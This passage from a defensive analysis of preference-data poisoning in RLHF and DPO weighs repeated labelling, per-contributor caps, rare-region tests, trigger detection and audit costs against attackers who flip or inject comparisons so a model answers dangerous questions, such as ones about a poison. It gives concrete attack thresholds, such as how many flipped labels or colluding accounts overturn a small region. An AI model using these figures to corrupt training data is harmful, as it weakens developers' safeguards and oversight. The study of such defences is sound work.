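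Repeated labelling works less well on contested questions. Suppose each comparison gets three labels, one of them from an attacker. If the two honest annotators each prefer refusal only 55% of the time, both choose it in 30% of cases, and the attacker's choice wins the rest. With five labels and one attacker, refusal still wins only 39% of the time. The calculation also assumes that annotators choose independently, but three accounts may belong to one person, and three answers from the same corrupted AI judge are little better than one. Voting also doesn't help if an intruder changes the labels afterwards.

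Relabelling injected comparisons can give the developer useful clean data. If an attacker adds 33 comparisons that favour answering and honest annotators relabel them, about 30 will favour refusal.

These figures also come from a simplified model. Yang and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, assume each comparison has a single label, so their experiments do not show how much repeated labelling would reduce an attack's success.

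### Limits on each contributor

A limit on each person's share of the whole dataset does little to protect a rarely sampled region. If each person may supply up to 1% of 100,000 comparisons, one person can supply 1,000, which could include all 40 about the poison. A limit on each person's share of the region is much more effective. Annotators who reverse every label for refusal need to supply about 44% of the region's labels to overturn a 90% majority. If each person may label at most 10% of the region, that takes five people working together.

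With this limit, it takes five people to supply half the comparisons in a region, whether it has 40 or 20,000. That removes much of the advantage a lone attacker has in a small region. But each of the five would need only four labels in the small region, compared with 2,000 in the large one. On a voting site where anyone can open several accounts, the small region would still be much easier to corrupt.

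The limit also requires enough contributors. In the red-teaming project by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 workers made 80% of the attempts, and a developer who needs toxicologists may struggle to find ten. Assigning prompts at random would prevent workers from choosing their topics but would waste their specialist knowledge. Published attacks generally start with a fixed number of corrupted examples, so they do not measure how well such limits would keep an attacker below that number.

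### Tests for rare situations

A small test can reveal the corruption if it covers the affected situation. Once 17 flips have overturned the majority, a purely local reward model scores the answer higher in every pair about the poison, so it would get about one of ten trusted pairs right instead of nine. A few flips would shrink the margin without changing which response scores higher, so the developer should record margins as well as accuracy.

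The developer also has to test the policy's own responses, because a corrupted reward model may not change the policy, and corrupted comparisons can change a policy trained with DPO, which uses no separate reward model. If the policy answers 1% of requests about the poison, the developer needs to sample about 300 responses to those requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one answer.

Other tests look for triggers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) edits text, aiming to preserve its meaning, until the reward model reverses its preference. It then examines the model's internal features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates the model's activity into simpler parts. This method suits a trigger such as "SUDO", which adds nothing to the meaning of a request. It seems less suited to a corrupted preference about a natural topic, because the model would prefer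 the wrong response however the request was worded, and there would be no reversal to detect.

For some agent tasks, the developer can use a fixed rule instead of preference labels, such as one that rewards an agent for checking a customer's identity before issuing a refund. But someone has to think of the situation before they can write the rule.

### The cost, and the problem of making a list

Each measure takes little work for one region, but the total work grows with the number of regions. If 500 regions have 40 comparisons each, together they contain 20,000 comparisons, which in this example is a fifth of the dataset.

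| Measure | Judgments for one region | Judgments for 500 regions |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel ten comparisons | 10 | 5,000 |
| Relabel all 40 | 40 | 20,000 |
| Build a validation set for influence scores | 50 | 25,000 |
| Add two labels to each comparison | 80 | 40,000 |
| Collect 210 new comparisons | 210 | 105,000 |

The last measure would more than double the dataset. At five minutes per expert judgment, it would take 8,750 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Relabelling ten comparisons per region would take about 420 hours. A developer could therefore start with this smaller audit and collect more data only where it finds a problem or where one wrong answer could do great harm.

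All of these measures except random assignment and repeated labelling of the whole dataset require the developer to know which situations to treat separately. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set might reveal an attack on one group, but note that the developer would have to know which groups an attacker might choose. With 200 substances, ten reasons for asking and five languages, there are 10,000 possible groups, and an attacker needs only one that the developer has not considered.

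A developer could group comparisons using the reward model's internal representations instead of writing the list by hand. In experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, groups made this way were the easiest to attack, which suggests that they are also sensible to audit. However, the 40 comparisons about one poison could still go unnoticed in a cluster of several hundred about dangerous substances, and smaller clusters would mean more relabelling. Clustering also cannot reveal a situation missing from the data. A developer can find most known poisons in a reference book, but predicting every unusual request that an agent handling refunds might receive is much harder.
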